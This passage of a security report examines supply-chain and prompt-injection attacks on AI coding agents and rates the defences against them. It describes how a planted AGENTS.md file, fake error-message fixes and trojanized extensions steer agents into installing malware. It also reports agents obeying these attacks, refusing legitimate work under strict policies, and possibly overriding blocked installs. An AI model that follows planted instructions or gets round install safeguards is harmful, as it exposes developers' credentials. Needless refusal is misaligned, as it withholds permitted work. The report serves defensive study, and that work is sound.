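A case from October 2026 is better evidence that an attacker's text can influence what an agent does outside a test. Coding agents read instruction files, often called AGENTS.md, from the folder where they start. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on October 22, reports that the company's monitoring software stopped an agent on a customer's computer from installing function-color, an npm package already known to be malicious. The agent was following an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder.

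Most of the file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026) reports that, near the end, the file presented the installation as setting up tools before the user's task. This gave the agent a reason to install the package whatever the user had asked for. Like a fake fix, the attack relied on the agent treating an extra installation as part of the job, although the file didn't mention a failure. Using an instruction file also fits Bagmar and Saraf's finding that agents question installation advice less when it appears in project files.

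Forever's researchers then ran the original file on an isolated machine. Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts, and the researchers also reproduced the attack on Claude Code. They showed, too, that a web page can save an AGENTS.md file to the Downloads folder without the user clicking anything.

The company caught the file and the attempted installation on a real machine, but it could not find out how the file had arrived, and it names no attacker. It built the web page itself. It therefore overstates its evidence when it cites this case to tell security managers that this kind of delivery "isn't theoretical".

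About half of Forever's customers had someone running a coding agent in the Downloads folder, and Claude Code alone had started there more than 1,300 times. These figures indicate how many people a planted file could reach, but only one such file has been reported so far.

### Commands that run without the model

Code editors, coding agents and package managers read configuration files in a project's folder, and some of those files can contain a command for the tool to run. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code*, published on June 6, 2026, explains how a worm called Miasma used such files for seven tools, including Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor and npm. The attackers did not have to get a model to run the commands, because the tools run them automatically.

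In one project, a change titled as a routine dependency update added six files. Its listed author was GitHub's automation service. Five of the files only launched the sixth, a program of more than four megabytes that searched for cloud, npm and GitHub credentials. GitHub's code search does not index files that large, so a search for the malware could find only the launchers.

Some of the tools run such commands when a developer installs the project's dependencies or tests it. Others run them when someone opens the folder or starts an agent there, usually after asking once whether to trust the folder. SafeDep believes developers click through that question without reading it.

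A developer who downloaded an infected project and started an agent to repair it could therefore lose their credentials before describing the error. The harness or the editor runs the command without involving the model, so the attack doesn't depend on the developer trusting the agent's fixes, and a more careful model wouldn't prevent it.

SafeDep counted 121 repositories where the attackers planted files. The number of developers who opened one is unknown. SafeDep links Miasma to the Shai-Hulud worms but does not name a culprit in its account of the files. It has also seen the same method of disguising code in campaigns it considers unrelated, so similar code would be weak evidence of who wrote it.

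CodingEagles, a small software firm, makes a stronger claim about an agent's role in a campaign called PolinRider. Its *Post-mortem* (June 4, 2026) reports malicious code in the configuration files of more than eight projects on a development machine. The firm traced the code to tailwind-animator, an npm package that posed as a tool for animating web pages. The firm believes that its coding agent read instructions hidden in the package and then copied the malicious code into every project it worked on.

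The post does not reproduce those instructions. The malware did not need an agent to spread. It ran with full access to the machine's files whenever someone built an infected project, so it could have altered the other projects itself.

The firm's other clues also have simpler explanations. Its agent's output mentioned batch files that didn't belong to the project, which the firm considers a symptom of prompt injection. But the agent could have read nearly identical names in the projects' lists of files to ignore, where the malware had added them. The session records also contained two unusual numbers, which the firm takes as proof that the malware had run repeatedly. Both numbers appear in the malware's code, so they would have shown up whenever the agent displayed an infected file. The agent did flag the suspicious code. It may also have helped to spread the malware, but the post doesn't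 establish that it did.

CodingEagles attributes the campaign to North Korea's Lazarus Group and says it reached more than 1,900 GitHub repositories. Both claims come from other sources, and CodingEagles' own evidence covers only its own projects.

### A tampered copy of Claude Code

On October 29, 2026, an attacker placed altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the marketplace where users of the code editor Cursor get add-ons. According to OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026), the attacker inserted 66 lines ahead of the real extension's code and left the rest unchanged. The added lines ran after the editor started and did not involve the model.

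The malicious code sent details about the computer to the attacker and tried to enable remote login. Cursor's *Security notice*, published the same day, says that remote login would have failed on most computers because it required administrator rights. But the code left the attacker's login key on the machine, along with scripts that kept trying to enable it, and removing the extension did not remove the key or the scripts.

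Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on November 13, estimates that at most 5,000 users received the altered extension during the roughly 11 hours it was available. It also traces how the attacker got in:

1. Fireworks, an outside company with which Cursor shared data, exposed an access key that Cursor had issued to it.
2. The attacker used the key to copy records of coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025. A few of the records contained credentials that nobody had removed.
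3. Those credentials gave access to other services that Cursor used, where the attacker found more.
4. One of the stolen credentials let the attacker replace the stored copies of the extension from which Cursor's marketplace served downloads.

Agents contributed to this attack through their session records, not through a bad decision. A session record can contain any password or key that the agent read or the developer typed, and another company may end up with a copy.

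OpenSourceMalware initially reported that the malicious version came from Open VSX, the public registry that supplies Cursor's marketplace. Cursor found that Open VSX had never hosted it. Cursor's account is more credible on this point because it followed two weeks of investigation and places the failure in Cursor's own systems, which the company had an incentive not to admit. Cursor has not named an attacker.

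### Warnings from Google and Amazon

Google Threat Intelligence Group warned in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on September 8, that attackers are targeting AI coding tools more widely. Coker's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026) reports that the tracker singles out UNC6780, Google's name for a criminal group that has compromised packages on PyPI, npm and Docker Hub, a store of ready-made software environments.

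The group's malware steals publishing tokens from the memory of automated build machines, which the group uses to release altered packages that pass automated trust checks. The malware also adds or changes files in the hidden folders that coding assistants use in a project, where developers are unlikely to notice them. The group then collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals. Google expects imitators, partly because the malware's source code is now public.

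This is good evidence that criminals are familiar with agents' files, but weaker evidence that they manipulate agents, because Coker reports that the planted files are meant to avoid detection. Google also thinks that faster development with AI has probably led people to examine packages less carefully. This is a plausible judgement rather than a measurement.

Amazon's findings concern North Korea. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks*, which MeriTalk dates to July 29, 2026, links four compromised npm packages to one group, known as Sapphire Sleet or BlueNoroff among other names:

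- typo-crypto, in March 2025
- debug and chalk, in September 2025
- axios, in March 2026.

Amazon has medium confidence in the link, which rests on similarities in the attackers' servers, code and methods. The first package had few downloads, and Amazon thinks the group used it for practice. For the other three, the group deceived a trusted maintainer and then published a malicious update. Axios alone has more than 100 million downloads a week. Amazon also cites an estimate by Wiz Research that the debug and chalk compromise affected about one in ten cloud environments within two hours. An agent could have installed any of these updates, but so could any automated system that fetched the latest version.

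Amazon is more tentative about attacks that exploit a model's judgement. It calls slopsquatting an "emerging" technique and gives no example of a victim. It expects attackers to hide instructions in malicious packages more often, mainly to persuade AI scanners that the code is safe. If that works, attackers could fool both the agent and an AI reviewer placed between it and the registry.

Researchers link the groups they call Famous Chollima, Lazarus Group and Sapphire Sleet to North Korea. Security companies draw the boundaries between such groups differently, so the three attributions do not confirm one another.

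### How much harm has come from fake fixes

| Case | Suspected attacker | Known reach | Whether an agent had to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptMink, from September 2025 | Famous Chollima | 60 packages, victims unknown | Yes, unless a person chose the package |
| AGENTS.md in Downloads, reported October 2026 | Unknown | One computer, installation blocked | Yes |
| Miasma, reported June 2026 | Not named | 121 repositories | No |
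| PolinRider, reported June 2026 | Lazarus Group | More than 1,900 repositories | No, though one firm says its agent spread the malware |
| Claude Code extension, October 2026 | Unknown | At most 5,000 users | No |

There is almost no confirmed harm from agents acting on criminals' fake fixes. Investigators have caught only one agent following an attacker's text, which was not a fix, and a monitoring program stopped that agent. The trading program in the PromptMink case could have exposed its users' cryptocurrency wallets, but Pezo reports no theft. The npm worms and the North Korean compromises did far more damage, and none of them relied on deceiving an agent.

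Attackers may have had easier options than fake fixes. Someone who can change the files in a project can plant a command that runs automatically, as Miasma did, so the attack doesn't depend on how a model responds. Fake fixes are more useful to an outsider who can only submit a crash report or post a comment. Criminals have also had little time to copy the published demonstrations, since Tenet and 0DIN described theirs only in June 2026.

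The lack of reports is only weak evidence that such attacks are not happening. Most systems would record an agent's installation as the developer's own action, and Wu and colleagues found that few developers log what their agents do. If someone misuses a stolen token weeks later, the victim may have no way to trace the theft to a fix that seemed to work.

The known cases were also discovered in ways that most victims could not rely on. Forever's software raised an alert because function-color was already known to be malicious, and it might have missed a newly created package. ReversingLabs could connect Claude to PromptMink because the trading program's code was public and the change listed Claude as a co-author. It would not have had this evidence if the project had been private.

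Cleaning up malware can also destroy evidence. CodingEagles deleted 1.7 gigabytes of agent session records because they contained traces of the malware. Those records might have shown whether the agent had followed hidden instructions.

Many cases could have occurred even though none has been publicly confirmed. Nobody has measured what share of cases investigators recognise and publish. If that share is *q*, and each case comes to light independently, the true number could be as high as about 3/*q* at the usual 95% confidence level. That would mean up to 30 cases if one in ten becomes public, or up to 300 if one in a hundred does.

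The lack of published cases is some evidence that no large attack has happened. Security companies have a strong commercial interest in publishing the first confirmed case, and Forever published a full report on a single blocked installation. A fake fix that compromised thousands of developers at once would probably have drawn attention quickly, as the npm worms did, but a handful of thefts from individual developers could easily have gone unnoticed.

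## Which defences break which premise

A defence only has to break one of the five premises. Developers could break the first by fixing errors themselves, but they would lose the benefit of having an agent, so practical defences target the other four. Many of the defences introduced in 2026 protect registries and installers. They work well against infected releases of popular packages, but do little against a fake fix that doesn't involve a registry.

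### Making packages harder to hijack

The npm worms spread using stolen publishing tokens, so GitHub, which runs npm, is reducing what a token can do. With staged publishing, an automated build can upload a new version, but the version becomes public only after a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. GitHub has also introduced tokens that can upload a version for approval but cannot release it (*Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation*, 2026). Some older tokens can still publish directly, but GitHub expects to end this around January 2027 (*npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation*, 2026).

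A thief with a stage-only token could not release infected versions the way ChainDrop did, but could still do lesser damage, such as marking good versions as deprecated. Stage-only tokens also make more work for maintainers, many of them volunteers, who have to approve each release by hand and notice when one isn't theirs.

Since July 2026, PyPI has rejected new files for releases more than 14 days old. This blocks a different attack, in which someone with a stolen token adds a malicious file to an old release that people have trusted for years. PyPI knows of no case where this has happened, according to its *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026).

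These measures don't stop an attacker from publishing a package under a new name, which is all that slopsquatting or a false Sentry report needs.

### The flaw in npm's Trusted Publishing

Trusted Publishing removes the need for a stored token. A maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository may publish a package, and npm accepts releases from that repository's automated build. This leaves less for malware to steal from a developer's machine.

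The security company Bloom Security found that npm identified the trusted repository by its name instead of its permanent ID. A GitHub name can pass to someone else, for example when an owner renames an account and a stranger registers the old name. The stranger could then presumably publish from a repository that npm still trusted. Adebayo (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* that the flaw affected more than 1,500 packages with over 10 million downloads in total, and that an attacker could have exploited it without stealing any credentials. GitHub released a fix on October 2, 2026, almost four months after Bloom's report.

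Bloom also blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the affected packages. That package was open to attack but not necessarily malicious, so the incident isn't evidence that anyone exploited the flaw.

The flaw affects any defence that relies on a record of a package's origin, because the record could have named the right repository while a stranger controlled it. Trusted Publishing is still better than leaving tokens on thousands of machines, partly because GitHub could fix the flaw centrally.

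### Waiting before installing a new release

People often discover malicious releases of popular packages within hours, so many tools can now skip versions that are too new. Nesbitt (2026), in *Package Manager Trends*, found that this feature appeared in more package managers than any other between May and September. The defaults differ:

| Tool | Default wait for a new release |
|---|---|
| npm 12 (JavaScript) | None, but users can set one |
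| pnpm since version 11 (JavaScript) | 24 hours |
| Yarn, recent versions (JavaScript) | 3 days |
| Cargo in Rust 1.100 | None, but users can set one |
| Composer 2.11 (PHP) | None, but users can set one |
| Dependabot (GitHub's automatic updates) | 3 days, except for security fixes |

The npm and pnpm entries come from Robert, a blogger who checked release dates in the registry. The University of Cambridge's *Use package managers securely* recommends Yarn to the university's developers because of Yarn's defaults. For Cargo, The Hacker News' *GitHub Launches npm Firewall to Block Malicious Packages Before Installation* (2026) predicted a seven-day default, but InfoQ's *Rust 1.100 Ships the Never Type after Ten Years* (2026), written after the release, describes the setting as opt-in.

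Waiting 24 hours before installing new releases would have protected users from the malicious LiteLLM releases, which PyPI removed within hours, and probably from the August ChainDrop outbreak too. PyTorch's users would have needed to wait about a week to avoid torchtriton. No practical wait would have stopped the event-stream attack, which went unnoticed for months.

Waiting periods work less well against fake fixes, because an attacker who plans to send a false crash report can publish a malicious package a month earlier and let it age. Few people will install an obscure package in that time, so the malware may go unnoticed. Waiting periods therefore protect mainly against sudden changes to packages that many people use and watch.

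The wait also has to start from a date that the publisher can't change. The date in Composer's package records came from the publisher's own files, so an attacker could have backdated a malicious release. Version 2.10 left out the cooldown for this reason, according to *Composer 2.11 Cooldown Policy* (Shocm, 2026).

The main drawback is delay, which is harmful when the new version repairs a security flaw. Dependabot avoids this by proposing security updates immediately, as GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) explains. For ordinary updates, the delay seems tolerable. Jurković (2026), in *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old*, describes a company that makes npm and PyPI releases wait seven days. Its system refused 71 downloads in the first twelve days. The ones Jurković examined were normal releases, so they don't show that the wait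 has blocked an attack, but twelve days is too short a period to expect one.

### Mirrors, allowlists and package firewalls

Jurković's company enforces its wait with a proxy, a server that handles every download from the public registries to the company's machines. A private mirror works similarly but stores its own copies of packages. Either can enforce an allowlist, which lets developers and agents install only approved packages.

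An allowlist is the strongest of these defences against invented names and unknown packages in fake fixes, because it blocks any unapproved package, however old or convincing. But somebody has to maintain the list. Bloom estimates that agents install nearly 350 packages a month on some developers' machines. Many of those must be repeats, but agents will still regularly need new packages, and slow approval would encourage developers to bypass the list.

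In October 2026 GitHub released a preview of a package firewall, which checks downloads before they reach coding agents and build machines. An administrator can have it block:

- versions with a malware warning or a serious known flaw
- versions below a minimum age, which is one day by default
- versions without a signed record of how they were built, if earlier versions had one
- packages that have recently added install scripts.

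Users can ask an administrator for an exception. The firewall is sensible because its rules don't depend on the agent's judgement. But GitHub (2026) offers it only to Enterprise Cloud customers and only for npm packages. Each machine also has to use the firewall instead of the public registry, so a company should block direct access to the registry. Otherwise an agent could bypass the firewall by changing the installer's settings.

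### Warnings and policies in the agent's instructions

The easiest way to reduce deference is to add a warning to the agent's standing instructions. Fu and colleagues tested two versions against their ten attacks. One was a general warning that command output, failed tests and tool responses might contain unsafe instructions, with an instruction to reject harmful requests. The other was a strict policy that banned specific kinds of action, including reading secrets, changing permissions and installing packages that an attacker had chosen.

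Each attack was paired with a legitimate request that reached the agent through the same kind of failing test, and each request was run 15 times per model. For the package attack, the legitimate request was to install a real package that the project needed.

| Instruction | Model | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed | Attacker's package installed | Needed package installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
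| General warning | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.7% | 100% | 15/15 | 15/15 |
| General warning | GPT-5.4-mini | 66.0% | 88.7% | 0/15 | 0/15 |
| Strict policy | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0% | 60.7% | 6/15 | 15/15 |
| Strict policy | GPT-5.4-mini | 11.3% | 20.7% | 0/15 | 3/15 |

Sonnet followed 98.0% of the attacks without the general warning, and adding the warning in the same harness made almost no difference. With the warning, GPT-5.4-mini stopped installing the attacker's package but also stopped installing the needed one.

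The strict policy blocked most attacks, but GPT-5.4-mini completed only about a fifth of the legitimate tasks under it. Sonnet did better, though in six of its nine remaining failures it installed the attacker's package. The policy in effect banned packages chosen by an attacker, so Sonnet still had to work out who had chosen each one.

A strict policy can block more legitimate requests than attacks. Under such a policy, GPT-5.4-mini carried out 17 of 30 attacks that deleted the agent's history or changed file permissions, but only 2 of the 30 legitimate requests paired with them. The policy worked best against an attack that told the agent to repeat a test a hundred times. Both models refused all of those attacks and completed every legitimate version. The number of repetitions made the attack easy to recognise, whereas a malicious installation has no such obvious sign.

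Security prompts also tend to help only with the dangers they mention. Bagmar and Saraf gave three Codex models increasingly specific advice to check where packages came from. Detection of a hidden package source rose from 0% to 93%, but detection of a vulnerable version stayed at 0%. When a prompt mentioned versions, the models detected a vulnerable version in all 10 runs, up from 2 of 10. A developer would need to foresee every kind of attack to write a complete prompt.

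In LogJack, Shah's instruction not to carry out any fixes stopped most models from following planted fixes. It also stopped all the dangerous commands that models had requested after reading harmless logs. The instruction suits an agent that only has to diagnose a problem.

### Filters that look for planted instructions

A company can also scan text for planted instructions before the model reads it. Shah tested such filters on the 32 planted remedies in LogJack. Microsoft's filter caught one, Google's caught none, and an open-source filter caught one but also flagged a harmless log. Amazon's filter did not inspect tool results.

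The filters detected the same attacks when Shah removed the surrounding log text. Timestamps and error codes apparently made the commands look like ordinary maintenance advice. A fake fix is disguised in the same way, so companies should not rely on these filters to protect a debugging agent.

Checking the agent's commands before they run worked somewhat better, because dangerous commands have recognisable patterns. Shah suggests allowing commands that only read information, asking a person about those that change something, and blocking the riskiest, including shell commands. Blocking shell commands suits a cloud-monitoring agent but would prevent a coding agent from doing most of its work.

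### Limiting what each source can ask for

The strict policy failed on legitimate tasks because its rules didn't take into account who had asked for an action. Adding a login key is reasonable if the developer wants it, but dangerous if the instruction comes from a stranger's error message. Fu and colleagues therefore propose that harnesses track where inputs come from and limit what each source can influence.

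Suppose a backend run by another team reports that a test failed because a package is missing:

1. The harness labels the message as coming from the backend.
2. Its rules let the backend describe its own failures, but not choose software for the developer's machine.
3. The agent uses the message as evidence about the failure and looks for a fix in sources that the developer trusts, such as the project's approved dependencies.
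4. If the agent still requests the package that the backend named, the harness blocks the installation or asks the developer.

This defence addresses deference most directly, because the agent can still learn from an error without obeying it. However, Fu and colleagues did not build or test such a system. Step 4 is a major difficulty because the harness has to identify which text led to the command. A model reads everything in one prompt and may combine a backend's message with a project file and its own memory.

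Labels can also be too broad. A harness could correctly label a false crash report as coming from Sentry, even though a stranger wrote the "Resolution" inside it. Sentry would have to mark which parts of a report outsiders can write. The harness would then have to keep those marks separate from the text, because Choi and colleagues showed that attackers can imitate such marks.

Some research systems, such as CaMeL, separate outside data from the logic that decides what an agent does. This separation works well when the developer can specify the steps in advance. It is harder to apply when repairing an unknown error, because the next step usually depends on what the last error contained.

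### Turning off install scripts

Skipping install scripts by default targets the execution premise. pnpm adopted this default in January 2025, and npm followed eighteen months later with version 12. npm 12 also refuses packages from Git repositories and web addresses unless the user allows them, so a fake fix can't simply point npm to a file on an attacker's server.

Attackers had already bypassed checks that looked only for install scripts by using a small build file, which could make npm run code during installation even if the package listed no script. Socket, which had seen several waves of this attack, notes that npm 12 blocks it too.

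Some packages need their install scripts, so developers have to approve exceptions. OpenSourceMalware warns that after a few broken builds "the approval becomes a reflex". Blocking these scripts by default also doesn't affect code that runs after installation.

pnpm has begun to offer finer controls. Nesbitt (2026), in *This Week in Package Management*, describes a new setting that records what each dependency may do. The same release can also copy skills from a project's direct dependencies into the folders that coding agents read, once the developer approves them. This is convenient, but it gives package authors a new way to send instructions to an agent, so developers should review those skills as carefully as code.

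### Isolation and limited network access

A harness can run the agent in a container or on a separate machine that has the project's files but none of the developer's credentials. This is the best general defence because it doesn't depend on recognising the attack.

Isolation is somewhat inconvenient because an agent may need a private package, a test database or access to a cloud service. Each credential the developer adds gives an attacker something to steal, though temporary credentials with narrow permissions reduce the loss. The isolation also has to cover outside tools, since the Codex sandbox does not cover tools connected through MCP.

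Isolating an agent protects the machine it runs on, but not necessarily the software it changes. Nesbitt takes an example from a list of agent risks by the security organisation OWASP. An agent fixing a build in a temporary sandbox regenerates the lockfile, which records the exact version of every dependency, and picks up a release with a backdoor. The sandbox disappears, but the new lockfile may end up in the project and cause other machines to install the backdoor. Reviewers should therefore compare the dependencies before and after a repair, even if the agent worked in isolation.

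Network limits make theft harder because stolen data has to leave the machine. The agent still needs to download packages, so a good setup allows connections only to a company mirror and a few necessary services. GitHub has a network firewall for automated builds in technical preview, but it currently only records outgoing connections, which may help investigate a theft but won't prevent one.

### Checks before installation

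None of the harnesses that Bagmar and Saraf tested had an automatic package check, so they wrote one for Claude Code in about 400 lines of Python. It intercepts pip commands and looks for seven problems: a name close to that of a popular package, a package that doesn't exist, a very new package, an untrusted source, a source hidden in a dependency file, altered installer settings and a version with a known flaw.

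The check caught 10 of the 11 attacks tested. It missed the package that an error message recommended, because the package was real and nothing about its name or source was suspicious. The agents refused that package every time, but they installed the vulnerable versions that the check caught. Together, the check and the agents' own refusals would have covered all 11 attacks.

The name and source checks raised few false alarms, flagging 5 of the 1,000 most-downloaded packages on PyPI (0.5%). At that rate, a machine on which agents install 350 packages a month would produce about two false alarms a month. The real number could be higher, since less popular packages may have more unusual names and the estimate leaves out warnings about known flaws.

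The test favoured the check, because Bagmar and Saraf designed the check to catch these attacks. The check also works only when the command names the packages, and some Python tools install whatever a project's files list. A stronger version would examine every package the installer was about to use.

Bagmar and Saraf also recommend different rules for different sources. An agent could install from PyPI or a company's own registry without asking, but would need confirmation before using an unknown server. This would have stopped most of the source attacks in their study, with little interruption to a developer who rarely adds new servers.

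### Approval requests that show what will run

Hall and Engelbrecht advise showing developers everything a setup command will run, including fetched text. This needs a further safeguard, because an attacker's server could return harmless text when the harness prepares the approval request and malicious text when the script runs. The harness would have to save the text it displayed and make the script use that copy. If it can't, it should warn developers that the command will run external code that nobody can inspect in advance.

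### When a defence produces an error

An agent may treat a blocked installation as another error to fix. ekse (2026) shows in *Dependency cooldowns in rust* that when Cargo rejects a version as too new, the error message suggests an older one but also includes the setting that overrides the wait. If an agent uses the override, Cargo records the new version in the project's lockfile and installs it from then on without raising the error again, so one bad choice could affect everyone who works on the project.

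An agent could similarly undo npm's script blocking by approving the script that a broken package needs. Nobody seems to have measured how often agents do this. Even so, harnesses should require a person's approval before an agent changes a security setting. Placing the rule on a company proxy is safer still, because the agent can't edit it there.

A defence can fail when the package manager is out of date. Cargo versions before 1.100 print a warning but install the package anyway, and Nesbitt reports that an old version of pnpm ignored its waiting period altogether. npm 12 and pnpm 12 stop when they find a setting they don't recognise, so the user at least sees the problem.

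### The 0DIN attack against each defence

In the 0DIN demonstration, the malicious package was part of the repository the developer had downloaded, and the agent ran its setup script directly. Defences that act on registries or installations therefore have nothing to inspect. Nobody has tested the other defences on this attack, so the table gives their likely results.

| Defence | Likely effect | Reason |
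|---|---|---|
| Publishing controls, waiting periods, mirrors and package firewalls | None | The package didn't come from a registry |
| Install scripts off | None | The agent ran the setup command itself |
| Check before installation | None | The setup command wasn't an installation |
| Filter for planted text | Probably none | The error message was short and looked ordinary |
| General warning | Probably none | The command didn't look harmful |
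| Strict policy | Uncertain | The agent would have to read the script to see the danger |
| Instruction not to carry out fixes | Uncertain | The setup notes presented the command as a normal first step |
| Limits on each source | Could stop it | The rules would have to treat the downloaded project as untrusted |
| Isolation without credentials | Limits the damage | The attacker gets a session with little to steal |
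| Strict network limits | Stops it or limits the damage | The script can't fetch the command, or the attacker can't connect |
| Approval showing only the command | Little | The command looked harmless |
| Approval showing the script and fetched text | Could stop it | The developer would have to read it and refuse |

The network limits would need to cover DNS, the system that computers use to look up internet addresses, because the script fetched its hidden command from a DNS record. Many networks leave DNS lookups open. The command could then still run, but blocking other outgoing connections would stop the attacker from using it to control the machine. However, the attacker could have stored a command that needed no further connection, such as one that deleted the project's files.

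It is hard to limit how far the agent defers to each source here, because the developer asked it to get the project running, which seems to give the project's own instructions some authority. A workable rule might let an unfamiliar project run code only in isolation until the developer decides to trust it. This would limit both deference and execution, and it would protect developers even if the agent believed the error message.

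### Who should bear the cost

Much of the work currently falls to developers, who have to configure the sandbox, set the waiting period and read the approval requests. They are poorly placed to do it because each of them has to learn about the same attacks, and a setting that requires effort will mainly protect people who were already careful. GitHub's approach in 2026 was better in this respect. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) notes that many of GitHub's changes altered defaults instead of adding options.

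Agent makers should bear the largest share of the responsibility. They decide whether a harness isolates commands, checks packages and tracks sources, and one change can protect all their users. They also profit from the speed that makes careful review difficult. Isolation makes an agent harder to set up and will sometimes cause it to fail at a legitimate repair. But it would have limited the damage even in the 0DIN case, and a small pre-install check seems affordable for companies of this size.

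Cloud companies that sell filters have a narrower responsibility, but they should at least be clear about what their products miss. When Shah reported that planted remedies got past Google's filter, Google replied that such bypasses were "not in scope, regardless of how serious, creative, or easy the exploit is". Google was describing the limits of its bug-reward programme and may still improve the filter, but customers should assume that they bear the risk.

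Registries are the right place to deal with stolen tokens and infected releases, because their measures also protect people who don't use agents. They can't reasonably vouch for every new package, and some of the extra work of stricter publishing falls on unpaid maintainers. Companies that depend on those maintainers' packages could help pay for it.

Services such as Sentry know which parts of a crash report came from the public, although they can't verify every report and can't reasonably be held responsible for every command that an agent runs after reading one. They could pass that information to agents, in a form that attackers can't imitate, far more easily than each customer could work it out. This would help only if agent makers built harnesses that used it.
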